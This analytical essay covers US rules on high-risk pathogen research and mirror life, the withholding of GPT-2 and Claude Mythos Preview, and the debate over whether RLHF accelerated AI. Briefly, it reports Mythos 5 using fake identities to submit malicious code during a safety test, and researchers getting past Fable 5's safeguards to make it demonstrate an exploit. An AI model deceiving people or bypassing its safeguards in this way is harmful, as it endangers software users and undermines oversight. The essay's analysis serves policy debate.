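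Tuberculosis is a surprising disease to find at the top of the list of suspended projects. It kills many people, but it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so scientists do not usually expect it to cause a sudden epidemic. It is probably there because the government counts making a pathogen resistant to a useful drug as a dangerous result, and much tuberculosis research is about resistance. Some of the other suspended projects studied the antibodies that people make against deadly viruses and did not work directly with pathogens. These details come from 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of an article in *Science*.

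P3CO had flagged four proposals in about seven years, while the 2025 order flagged about ten times as many projects within months. The comparison is rough, because the order covered existing awards and was not limited to potential pandemic pathogens. Even so, the research cannot have become ten times more dangerous in a year. The number of projects flagged seems to depend mostly on where officials set the threshold, and in 2025 two groups in the same agency set it differently. ASM objected in a letter that the paused research was already subject to close review, and that the suspensions would delay new treatments and diagnostic tests.

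### The 2026 policy

The United States Government (2026) issued its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* on 20 July. It bans federal funding for research that aims at any of seven results, achieves one, or has a substantial risk of doing so:

- making a biological agent more harmful;
- weakening immunity to it or the effect of a vaccine;
- making it resistant to treatment or harder to detect;
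- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- creating or reviving an eradicated or extinct agent.

The list has changed little in 22 years. It includes six of the Fink committee's seven classes, and its entry on stability and spread partly covers the seventh, turning an agent into a weapon. The committee wanted colleagues to discuss such research, but the government will now refuse to fund it. A separate rule forbids funding for life sciences research in "countries of concern". Purely computational research is generally exempt, even when it designs new agents, although a White House group will monitor work that combines biology and AI.

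Research that only might lead to one of the seven results can still receive funding if a new independent board finds that it does not meet the definition of dangerous research. The board will include specialists in fields such as microbiology, medicine, law enforcement and ethics, and should normally give its advice within 90 days. It must publish a yearly report on its recommendations.

Researchers do most of the predicting. Before applying for federal money, the scientist in charge must decide whether the project meets either definition and confirm this in writing. If it might, the scientist and a committee at the institution must analyse the risks and benefits, and later write a plan to prevent forbidden research. They must keep reassessing the work, and if it may have become dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, they must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours.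 A scientist who fails "to recognize and report unanticipated DGOF research" can lose existing grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years.

ASPR's page explaining the policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, says that it replaces several complex and subjective policies with one clear standard and is not meant to impede basic research. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, wrote that funding agencies would no longer be able to mark their own homework. He has a point, because under P3CO the agency that wanted to fund a project also decided whether anyone outside the agency should review it.

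The claim of clarity is weaker. A listed result counts only if it "could result in significant negative societal consequences", and a footnote says to weigh those consequences against the value of new medical products, so reviewers must still judge each case, even in the forbidden category. The policy says more than P3CO did about how likely a bad result must be. Experts must expect it with "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are possible but highly unlikely. But the policy gives no figure, so one reviewer might take this to mean one in a hundred and another one in five.

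In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), Lipsitch said the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gronvall thought it was meant to "put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease. Her more basic objection, also included in the translation on 虎嗅网, was that researchers do experiments because they cannot always predict the results. ASM said the broad categories would impede the response to future outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, told the University of Minnesota's CIDRAP that the country should instead invest in safer facilities and training (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

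Gronvall's objection is the hardest to answer. It counts against punishing people for failing to recognise what they did not anticipate, but it does not defeat the whole policy, because in many experiments, such as the bird flu studies, the dangerous result is the stated aim. The mousepox researchers did at least notice their result. A less alarming surprise might leave honest scientists unsure whether they had anything to report, and their safest course would be to report nearly everything or choose another subject.

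The policy was due to start working in mid-November 2026, but it did not. Its timetable required agencies to set up the board by 18 October and issue detailed guidance by 17 November, although another passage gives them until mid-January. On 24 November Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes, still listed NIH's guidance as awaited. In early December ASPR promised further details of the board "at a later date". The projects stopped in 2025 must wait for both the board and the guidance, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), so a pause introduced as temporary has lasted about a year and a half.

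### Mirror life

Under a footnote to the first of the seven results, making an agent more harmful "includes creation of mirror organisms". The US government thus stopped funding the creation of mirror life less than two years after the warning in *Science* in December 2024, and before anyone could make it. The footnote was probably necessary, because the rest of the list mostly covers changes to existing agents, and a mirror bacterium would be new.

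No government has outlawed mirror life by statute, and some researchers still consider a ban premature, according to the translation on 虎嗅网. Even if they are right, an early ban disrupts little research while nobody is trying to make mirror bacteria. The tuberculosis pause interrupted dozens of active projects on a disease that is killing people now. If both judgments prove to be false alarms, the tuberculosis pause will have done far more harm.

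The ban will mean giving up more as scientists get closer to building a mirror cell, since mirror molecules may make useful drugs. The policy does not mention these molecules, or the mirror ribosome, which one speaker at the National Academies workshop proposed as a stopping point. The ban covers research that "seeks" a forbidden result, so a laboratory that openly wanted to build a mirror cell could not use federal money even for the first steps, while one that took the same steps to make drugs probably could. The ban also does not cover privately funded research, which the government says it cannot fully control without new legislation.

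### Lists and case-by-case review

The American rules have used two kinds of list. One names particular pathogens, whose possession and transfer the government then controls. Such a list is easy to apply, but it doesn't cover pathogens that nobody has added yet, and adding one can do harm. During the pandemic, officials told GAO that listing the COVID-19 virus would impose extra reports and inspections on the clinics and laboratories that were diagnosing and treating patients (GAO found that the law let officials waive these rules for at most 60 days). The other kind names results, as the Fink committee and the 2026 policy do. It can cover pathogens that nobody has thought of, but it misses results that nobody expects, as happened with mousepox. It also treats very different organisms alike, which is probably why tuberculosis research came to dominate the pause.

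Case-by-case review handles such differences better. A group that looks at one project can consider how fast a disease spreads, ask for a safer design or approve only part of the work, as the P3CO group did. But the group reviews only the projects that others send it. A prohibition seems to suit a narrow class of work where the possible harm is extreme and little useful research would be lost, as with mirror organisms. For a class as broad as "resistant to treatment", where harmless and valuable projects far outnumber dangerous ones, review works better, provided that somebody also checks the projects that are never sent for review.

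The 2026 policy does allow such a check, because each year the board may randomly audit up to a quarter of the projects that scientists declared free of concern. P3CO had nothing comparable. If the board audited the full quarter and found five projects that scientists should have referred to it, there would probably be about fifteen more among the rest. That would be the first real estimate of how much dangerous-looking research scientists fail to flag in their own proposals, though it would be based on the board's opinion of what is dangerous rather than on actual harm.

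## Were the AI models withheld as dangerous in fact dangerous?

A government can refuse to pay for dangerous biology, but AI companies mostly pay for their own research and decide whether to release a finished model. OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 because it feared people would use it to produce large amounts of fake text. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it feared people would use it for cyberattacks.

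### What OpenAI feared and measured

GPT-2 learned to write by predicting the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening, it could continue for a page or more, and on familiar subjects about half of its attempts were reasonable. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing as possible misuses. OpenAI published a much smaller version and withheld the full one. It called this an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model. It mainly hoped to gain time for a discussion.

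In May 2019 the company adopted a *staged release*, publishing weaker versions of a model first and watching for misuse before publishing stronger ones. The versions differed in their number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of news stories written by the three larger versions.

| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 |
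|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The full model scored only slightly higher than the already public version, and OpenAI gave this as a reason for releasing it. The small difference is little evidence of how persuasive both versions were. In an earlier Cornell study, which used GPT-2 articles selected by a person, 72% of one group of readers found them credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the company's fullest account, reports that readers who noticed factual errors often explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

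Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned copies of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and the copies then wrote propaganda that fitted each ideology. This showed that extremists could use the model to produce propaganda, but not that any had tried.

OpenAI also built a detector, which recognised the full model's text with about 95% accuracy. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a detector in practical use would need 99.9% or more. Detectors need such high accuracy when generated text is rare. If GPT-2 wrote 1% of all posts and a detector misclassified 5% of both fake and genuine ones, about five of every six posts it flagged would be genuine.

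### How soon others caught up

The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that training the same model would cost another organisation about $100,000 and take at least a couple of months. He was roughly right. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and the chip maker NVIDIA had trained a version with more than five times as many parameters. A student in Munich who had reproduced the model planned to publish his version, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Students at Brown University published theirs in August, partly to show that the model could be reproduced.

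Withholding GPT-2 therefore delayed public access to a model of this kind by about six months. Even that delay depended on other developers withholding their models too. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, for example, at first held back the larger versions of their fake-news model, GROVER.

Howard doubted that a delay would help against the threat he considered most serious, a foreign government running a disinformation campaign, because a government could easily find $100,000, while small organisations that wanted to study the model and build defences often could not. But he also did not want the technology to appear without warning, and he concluded that he did not know whether OpenAI should have released it.

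### Two forecasts with different results

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its staff had been watching public forums, including some with a history of spreading disinformation. They found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, mostly with little technical understanding, but no sign that anyone was writing the code to do it. OpenAI thought press coverage of its own announcement had probably prompted the discussion, which had declined by mid-May.

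This finding is weaker than it sounds because OpenAI could not see what sophisticated criminals or governments were doing, and it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. The finding also came on the day of the full release, so it was mostly about the smaller versions. Still, The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* concludes seven years later that the feared harms never materialised, probably in part because alternatives were already available. The warning about GPT-2 itself looks like a false alarm, though its main downside was only a nine-month wait for the largest version.

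OpenAI had also predicted more broadly that people would misuse later models. Solaiman and colleagues expected that language models would take less and less skill to use, that text from larger models would be harder to detect, and that somebody would eventually offer a convenient service for producing text in bulk. They called this a substantial threat but could not tell when it would arrive.

This forecast was much more accurate. People have since used stronger models for fraud and propaganda. By 2026 the volunteers who maintain free software were also receiving many poor bug reports written by AI, which closely resembled the automated spam on OpenAI's list. But the forecast had no date, so it could hardly have failed. People who laughed at the warning in 2019 were right about GPT-2, but would have been wrong to dismiss the same warning about its successors.

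### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic had much more direct evidence of danger when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The model could also write *exploits*, programs that take advantage of a flaw. The Decoder reports that the model produced 181 working exploits in a test on the Firefox browser, where Anthropic's previous best model had produced two in several hundred attempts.

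In the Firefox test described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company had left out some of the browser's defences, and almost every success relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla had since fixed. Outside testers also found limits in an early version of the model. It completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours, but it failed on a simulated industrial network and found no new way out of a properly configured and updated test environment. In May Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the simulated attacks that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses as tests, so the finished model may not fail where the early version did.

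Anthropic gave the model to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software. They could use it only for defence, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. In June it extended access to about 150 more organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

Anthropic's own rules did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview. Its Responsible Scaling Policy ties precautions to what its models can do, and the company stated that the decision did not stem from that policy. Its assessment under the policy covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. To their credit, staff withheld the model anyway because of what they saw in testing.

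### Did the evidence hold up?

In June, the research group Epoch AI collected the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which combines about fifteen tests, mostly of how well a model writes exploits. On these tests, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. On that trend, a model this good would have arrived around November 2026.

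Much of that jump came from four sets of tests. Anthropic created one and supported the development of two others, which academics built. The fourth belongs to AISI, a government body, so it is the most independent support for Anthropic's claim.

It is harder to say how much better the model was than earlier models at finding flaws. According to Epoch AI, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But spending on the search also rose sharply, partly because of Anthropic's credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The start-up AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

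Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in curl, a widely used code library, and reported four false positives. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Curl is an unusually hard test because it is among the most heavily audited code in the world and its maintainers had already used several AI scanners. This result suggests that earlier AI tools were already very good at finding flaws, which fits Epoch AI's conclusion that the clear advance was in writing exploits.

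Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 free software projects, according to a May update to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 flaws that the model had rated as serious. About 91% were real, and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75 by the time of the update. Some of the rest had been reported too recently to be fixed, but several maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up.

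That backlog is the best argument for having withheld the model. Attackers with the same tool could have found many of the same flaws while defenders were still working through the list. Epoch AI thinks wide access would probably have forced defenders to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. The claim about what the model could do has largely held up, but because Anthropic withheld the model, the effects of a release, including whether attackers would have found flaws on a large scale, remain unknown.

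### From GPT-5.5 to Mythos 5

Sceptics thought the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 tested whether Mythos Preview was dangerous, because GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cybersecurity tests and no catastrophe followed. Epoch AI replies that some of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and that others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. On Epoch's own index, GPT-5.5 was only about 3 months ahead of the trend, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The lack of a catastrophe after its release is at best evidence about a somewhat weaker model, though the size of the gap is uncertain because the two models' intervals overlap.

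Anthropic made a model of this class public two months after saying that Mythos Preview was too risky to release. On 9 June it launched one model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, but separate AI systems screened requests and passed those about cybersecurity, and most about biology and chemistry, to a weaker model. Only the Project Glasswing partners received Claude Mythos 5, which didn't have the cybersecurity restrictions. Anthropic also began keeping records of all use of both models for 30 days so it could look for misuse.

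Three days later the US government imposed export controls on both models, and Anthropic suspended them for everyone because it could not check its users' nationality. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to get the model to identify several flaws and demonstrate how to exploit one. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including much weaker ones. If so, this incident was a false alarm. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of that, but anyone with access to the weaker models and Amazon's report could check the claim.

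*Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 used fake identities to submit malicious code on the code-sharing site GitHub during a July test by AISI. In this case the model itself acted harmfully, whereas Mythos Preview had been withheld because of the risk of misuse by attackers.

### How long withholding can work

Anthropic can screen requests to its own models, but nobody can screen requests to an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The effect of withholding a model therefore depends largely on how far open-weight models lag behind. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag in cybersecurity at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI estimated 6 to 7 months, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai (summarised in its *Open-weight models*).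 The two groups use different tests, so the higher figure does not mean the lag grew.

If a lag of 6 to 7 months also applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would match it in October or November 2026, though a model so far above the trend may take longer to match. Anthropic wrote in April that it would "not be long before such capabilities proliferate".

Uren (2026) argues, in the words of his title, that *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. He agrees with the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which warned in June that AI was speeding up attacks. In his reading, they no longer believe that anyone can keep these abilities from malicious users. That seems right in the long run, but "moot" goes too far. A delay of a few months is valuable if defenders use it to fix the worst flaws, though nearly worthless otherwise.

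The danger might look like October's scare over PHP, a programming language behind some 70% of websites. Researchers had found several bugs in PHP in 2024 but left them alone because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 another team used AI to develop working exploits and reported them privately (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*). Emergency fixes came out on 21 October. OpenAI called the problem one of the most impactful security issues in recent memory and said that advanced AI had found it before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*).

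Whittaker judges that a wave of mass hacking was "largely averted". Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether this was a real emergency or an overreaction. The lack of a hacking wave can't settle that, because defenders acted on the warning. The episode supports part of Anthropic's warning, since AI had turned bugs that experts considered harmless into a serious threat. Defenders also acted before attackers did, which was the purpose of Project Glasswing.

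### Are such warnings publicity?

A company that calls its model too dangerous to release also advertises the model's power. In 2019, as Howard summarises their view, many academics thought GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to generate hype. Howard agreed that the model was mainly a larger version of an earlier one, but replied that in technology the hard part is often showing that something can be done at all, and that people outside the field were stunned by the results.

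In KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), a former OpenAI intern recalls searching through a dialogue model's output in late 2016 for a single plausible sentence, and being shocked to read a whole coherent story by GPT-2. The AI magazine The Gradient published both a plea for release (*OpenAI*) and a defence of the company (*OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*), which argued that considering misuse before release is the only sustainable way for AI research to progress. The machine-learning engineer Chip Huyen, whom The Decoder quotes, thought the staged release did little good because others could so easily reproduce the work, but that it might set a useful precedent.

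Critics made the same charge about Mythos Preview, and Anthropic did have a commercial interest. Its partners would have to pay for the model once their free credits ran out, and some of the largest technology companies were now using it. The software developer Simon Willison acknowledged that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but he expected that the caution was justified in this case. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, had independently noticed that AI-written security reports, long a joke among maintainers, had suddenly become good. He was describing AI tools in general, so his observation is better evidence that the danger is real than that Mythos is especially dangerous.

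A warning can be good publicity and still be true, so the company's motives matter less than whether outsiders can check its claims. In 2019, outsiders could check OpenAI's claims about GPT-2 by building the model themselves, and the ease with which they did so undermined the case for withholding it. In 2026, they had to rely more on Anthropic, which chose who could use Mythos Preview and could not yet describe most of the flaws it had found. Even so, the evidence from AISI, Mozilla and others is hard to explain as marketing. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous model. Marketing is a more plausible explanation for the GPT-2 warning, though OpenAI's openness about its own doubts counts against it.

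### The advantage of a finished model

Anthropic and OpenAI were both judging models that already existed. Anthropic could count the exploits that Mythos Preview wrote, and outsiders could repeat some of the tests. OpenAI could read GPT-2's output but still seems to have been wrong about the harm, because the harm depended on whether people would bother to use the model, and no test of the model could measure that.

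Judging a research direction years ahead requires guessing both what the resulting models will be able to do and how people will use them. Anthropic attributes the hacking ability of Mythos Preview to its general skill at programming and reasoning. To catch this danger in 2019, a reviewer would have had to object to teaching language models to write code, which looked harmless and useful. Solaiman and colleagues listed code completion among the beneficial uses of GPT-2. OpenAI did not include breaking into software in its list of possible misuses, though it acknowledged that there could be "other applications we can't yet anticipate".

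## Did research on human feedback speed up dangerous AI?

In 2019, while OpenAI was holding back GPT-2, another of its teams was using *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) to train language models to write text that people preferred. The developers of RLHF meant it as a first step towards making advanced AI safe. Three years later, the method helped turn a language model into ChatGPT, and other people worried about AI accused the developers of speeding up the technology they feared.

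### How RLHF works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. It can then write fluently, but it is awkward to use because it may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. Developers usually train it next on good answers written by people, a form of *imitation learning*. RLHF adds training on people's judgments of the model's answers.

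People see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the *reward model*, which gives each answer a score r. The gap between two scores determines how likely a person is to prefer the first answer:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the reward model gives answer A 2 points and answer B 1 point, it predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. Training widens the gap a little if the rater picks A, and narrows it by nearly three times as much if the rater picks B. After many thousands of comparisons, the scores predict people's choices fairly well, even for answers that nobody has rated.

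The main model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score if the main model drifts far from its earlier behavior, because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to what people compared. If an answer scores 3 but the model is now 20 times as likely to write it as before, a penalty of 0.1 × ln 20 ≈ 0.3 leaves 2.7.

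The method is attractive because people can often recognise a good answer that they could not have written or defined. Its weakness is that training optimises for the reward model's score, which is an estimate of what people like, and what people like is a rough guide to what is true or good for them.

RLHF also takes much less computing and data than the first stage of training, which used about 98% of both for OpenAI's first major language model trained with RLHF. It mostly makes the model's existing abilities easier for users to reach.

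### From a safety idea to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work on RLHF, first wrote about the idea in 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to make an AI system do what people want was to train it on people's evaluations of its behavior, perhaps made with the help of AI assistants. He expected simple versions to run into trouble because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well until it was too late to correct it. He wanted researchers to work on remedies, but most of them thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they took no interest in what might go wrong later. RLHF was partly meant to show them that such training was practical.

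Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. He considered starting with simulated feedback, but his manager Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing. In that year's paper, people chose between short video clips of game-playing programs and simulated robots, and the programs learned from the choices. A first attempt with language models in 2017 did not look promising. Geoffrey Irving then built a larger team, which finished its first language project in 2019. Christiano took over the team when Irving left for DeepMind. By the time Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, the method seemed ready for products.

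OpenAI published InstructGPT in early 2022. Raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. By January 2023 it had an estimated 100 million monthly users, and UBS analysts could not recall a consumer internet app that had grown faster.

### Who saw it coming?

There is little record of what people predicted before the outcome was known. The clearest claim to foresight comes from Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. In early 2023 he wrote that he had argued for about two years that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling AI. That would mean he began around 2021, before InstructGPT. He also recalled Christiano thinking that so large an effect was unlikely, because companies would already have been working on the method if it were so valuable.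 But Habryka was writing after ChatGPT's success, and he added that he might be misremembering the details.

Christiano described his earlier position differently. He said he had always expected somebody to develop RLHF, and that his team did so before it mattered commercially so that safety researchers could start on the next problem sooner. The two accounts are compatible, because a person can expect a method to become important eventually and still be surprised by how soon it does.

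The commercial value was easier to see once InstructGPT existed. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a short commentary written soon after InstructGPT was published, predicted that it would be a big deal. The commentary argued that even people who cared only about capabilities should be interested, because the new model performed as well as one with about 100 times as many parameters. This was a good forecast, made some months before ChatGPT, but the research was largely complete by then, so the forecast could not have helped anyone decide in 2017 whether to start.

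Christiano's forecasts about the research were too optimistic. A working language version, and then a prototype of something more advanced, took about two and a half times as long as he expected. He also expected methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, to start giving interesting results with fairly small language models. He later estimated that the models needed to be about 100 times larger than he had thought. This weakens part of the safety case for starting early, because the follow-up work that RLHF was supposed to enable had to wait for larger models anyway.

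### Christiano's defence

In January 2023 Christiano published a defence of the work he had done on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. Much of it concerns the benefits to safety research. He argued that researchers can't productively study the harder problems of aligning AI until somebody has built the basic solution, because few people will care that RLHF would fail to fix some speculative problem if nobody has tried RLHF or seen the problem. He added that more ambitious proposals, including debate, use the same ingredients as RLHF, and that safety researchers need practice in making ideas work. If they avoided every problem whose solution might make AI useful, he thought, they would have little experience when it mattered.

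He then answered the charge of acceleration:

- RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". Imitation learning worked nearly as well, and various cruder tricks could fix the obvious faults.
- The more commercially important RLHF became, the more certain it was that others would develop it.
- Safety researchers were a small part of the field and were not trying to speed it up, so any general gain from their work was probably a small part of total progress.
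- Slowing AI by leaving it bad at doing what people want seemed unwise to him. He compared it to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes hurt more and voters turn against them.

He also thought that holding back progress would make later progress faster and more abrupt, which would partly cancel the delay. If people underestimate what existing models can do, they invest less at first and then catch up quickly. He preferred that the first truly powerful system cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion, presumably because that would leave less room for a sudden further increase. He expected most useful safety work to happen when researchers had nearly dangerous systems to study, which makes extra time at that stage more valuable than extra time in 2018.

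Critics also said that RLHF hides problems, because it teaches a model to stop behavior that looks bad while leaving behavior that is bad but looks fine. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that if companies didn't have it, they would use cruder fixes to hide the same faults. He wrote that each RLHF project needs its own argument that it addresses an important failure, and he did not claim that all work on RLHF was good.

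In a footnote added later, he guessed that he was among the 100 people who had most accelerated AI in those years, though not in the top 10, and that he had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He called this a wild guess. He did not think that bringing a ChatGPT-style awakening forward by a week was a major harm.

### The $10 billion reply

The first point baffled Habryka. ChatGPT had just become the most successful AI product so far, and he thought RLHF was almost the only thing that distinguished it from GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as an investment of about $10 billion would have, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. He attributed at least half of this effect to RLHF.

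Christiano explained ChatGPT's success differently. The underlying model had improved a lot since GPT-3, and OpenAI had trained it to hold a conversation and made it easy for anyone to use. Most people had not realised how good language models already were, but they would have found out soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He thought training on good example dialogues, without RLHF, would have had much the same effect.

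The closest thing to an experiment was a comparison between two models that OpenAI released in 2022. OpenAI trained the earlier one to imitate answers that raters scored highly and the later one with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the later model was only modestly better. Others pointed out that OpenAI might also have changed the underlying data, so the difference might not be due to RLHF alone. Ordinary tests may also miss how badly a chatbot behaves when people try to make it misbehave, which is what matters most to a large company.

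Microsoft's Bing chatbot seemed to illustrate this in February 2023, when it insulted and threatened some of its users. Relying on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained it with the next best method after RLHF, Habryka concluded that RLHF made the difference between a product that could be sold and one that could not. Others suspected that Microsoft had trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that some older models without RLHF did not. It could also search the web, which gave users another way to manipulate it. These other possible causes make the episode weak evidence for either side.

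The argument over $10 billion was partly a misunderstanding. Christiano at first called the figure totally unreasonable. Habryka explained that he was counting all AI investment, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano said he could probably accept that. He estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought very powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks, at least twice Christiano's highest figure, because he thought the extra money went more directly into building such AI than most investment did, and because he feared a race between companies less careful than the existing leaders.

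### Would others have done it anyway?

Christiano's second point, that others would have developed RLHF, drew the sharpest objection. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), from the London AI start-up Conjecture, argues that researchers should not assume an idea is obvious to everyone because it is obvious to them. It adds that few people were working at the cutting edge, and that they faced little market pressure before ChatGPT. It also cites chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to reason step by step. The technique took a few years to spread beyond a small circle of users, and once it was public, companies trained their models to reason this way.

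Conjecture also objects to the form of the argument. If every safety researcher reasons that others would soon do the work, each can justify speeding AI up a little, and the small accelerations "would quickly add up".

Suppose ten safety teams could each develop a method, and each goes ahead because the other nine would. No single team makes much difference, but together they are the reason the method exists. If companies with no interest in safety would also develop it, all ten teams could abstain and gain only a short delay. The effect of abstaining therefore depends on who else would develop the method. Christiano's main example was John Schulman, whom Dwarkesh Podcast's *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* credits with leading the creation of ChatGPT. Christiano thought Schulman, a specialist in reinforcement learning, would have developed RLHF or something equally good. Habryka replied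 that Schulman too was motivated by safety and might have listened to a forceful argument against it. The only other company Habryka knew of with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which he did not count as independent because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

Habryka's argument is stronger than Christiano's for the years before ChatGPT. About two and a half years passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT (Habryka wrote that it was a year and a half), and in that time no company outside this circle of safety-minded researchers built a comparable product. That suggests the method was less inevitable than Christiano thought, at least on a scale of months. Over five or ten years, someone would very likely have tried rewarding a language model for answers people liked.

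Another problem with the claim that others would have developed RLHF anyway is that it reduces the benefits of the work as much as the harm. If RLHF would otherwise have arrived six months later, Christiano's team made AI useful six months early, but also gave safety researchers only six extra months of practice. One critic in the comments concluded that the research must then have been neutral. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters a great deal and is the main effect of almost any scientific work. He is right, but then he cannot use the argument to dismiss the harm while still counting the full benefit. Habryka remembered people doing something like this in earlier conversations, when they said their work on RLHF probably would not happen without them.

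Conjecture wants a much higher standard of proof for any work that advances capabilities in the name of safety. Such work can bring money, prestige and attractive results, so people will find plausible arguments for it whether or not it is wise. Any one group can also go ahead without asking the others. These are good reasons for suspicion. Christiano also thought outside scrutiny was reasonable, because people become attached to their own projects and those least worried about a risk are the most likely to take it. But Conjecture asks for an overwhelming case, and hardly any research on making powerful AI safe could offer one before its results were known.

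### Weeks or months?

The size of the acceleration depends mainly on how much earlier RLHF arrived because of this team and what share of all AI progress during that time came from it. Both are unknown, but multiplying them gives a rough estimate. If RLHF arrived 12 months early and accounted for 10% of the progress in those months, then without it the field would have been 1.2 months further back by the time somebody else developed it. If it accounted for half the progress, the figure would be 6 months.

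| Lead | 1% of progress | 10% of progress | 50% of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 day | 9 days | 1.5 months |
| 12 months | 4 days | 1.2 months | 6 months |
| 24 months | 1 week | 2.4 months | 12 months |

These numbers are only illustrative, but they help show where the disagreement lies. Christiano's guess that his own contribution amounted to a few days fits a lead of a year and a share of about 1%. If Habryka is right that ChatGPT brought powerful AI forward by eight to sixteen weeks, and RLHF deserves half the credit, then RLHF accounts for four to eight weeks, which fits the same lead and a share of roughly 10%. The figures in the lower right of the table are correct only if RLHF drove about half of all progress for a year or more, which seems too much for a method that mainly made existing abilities easier to use.

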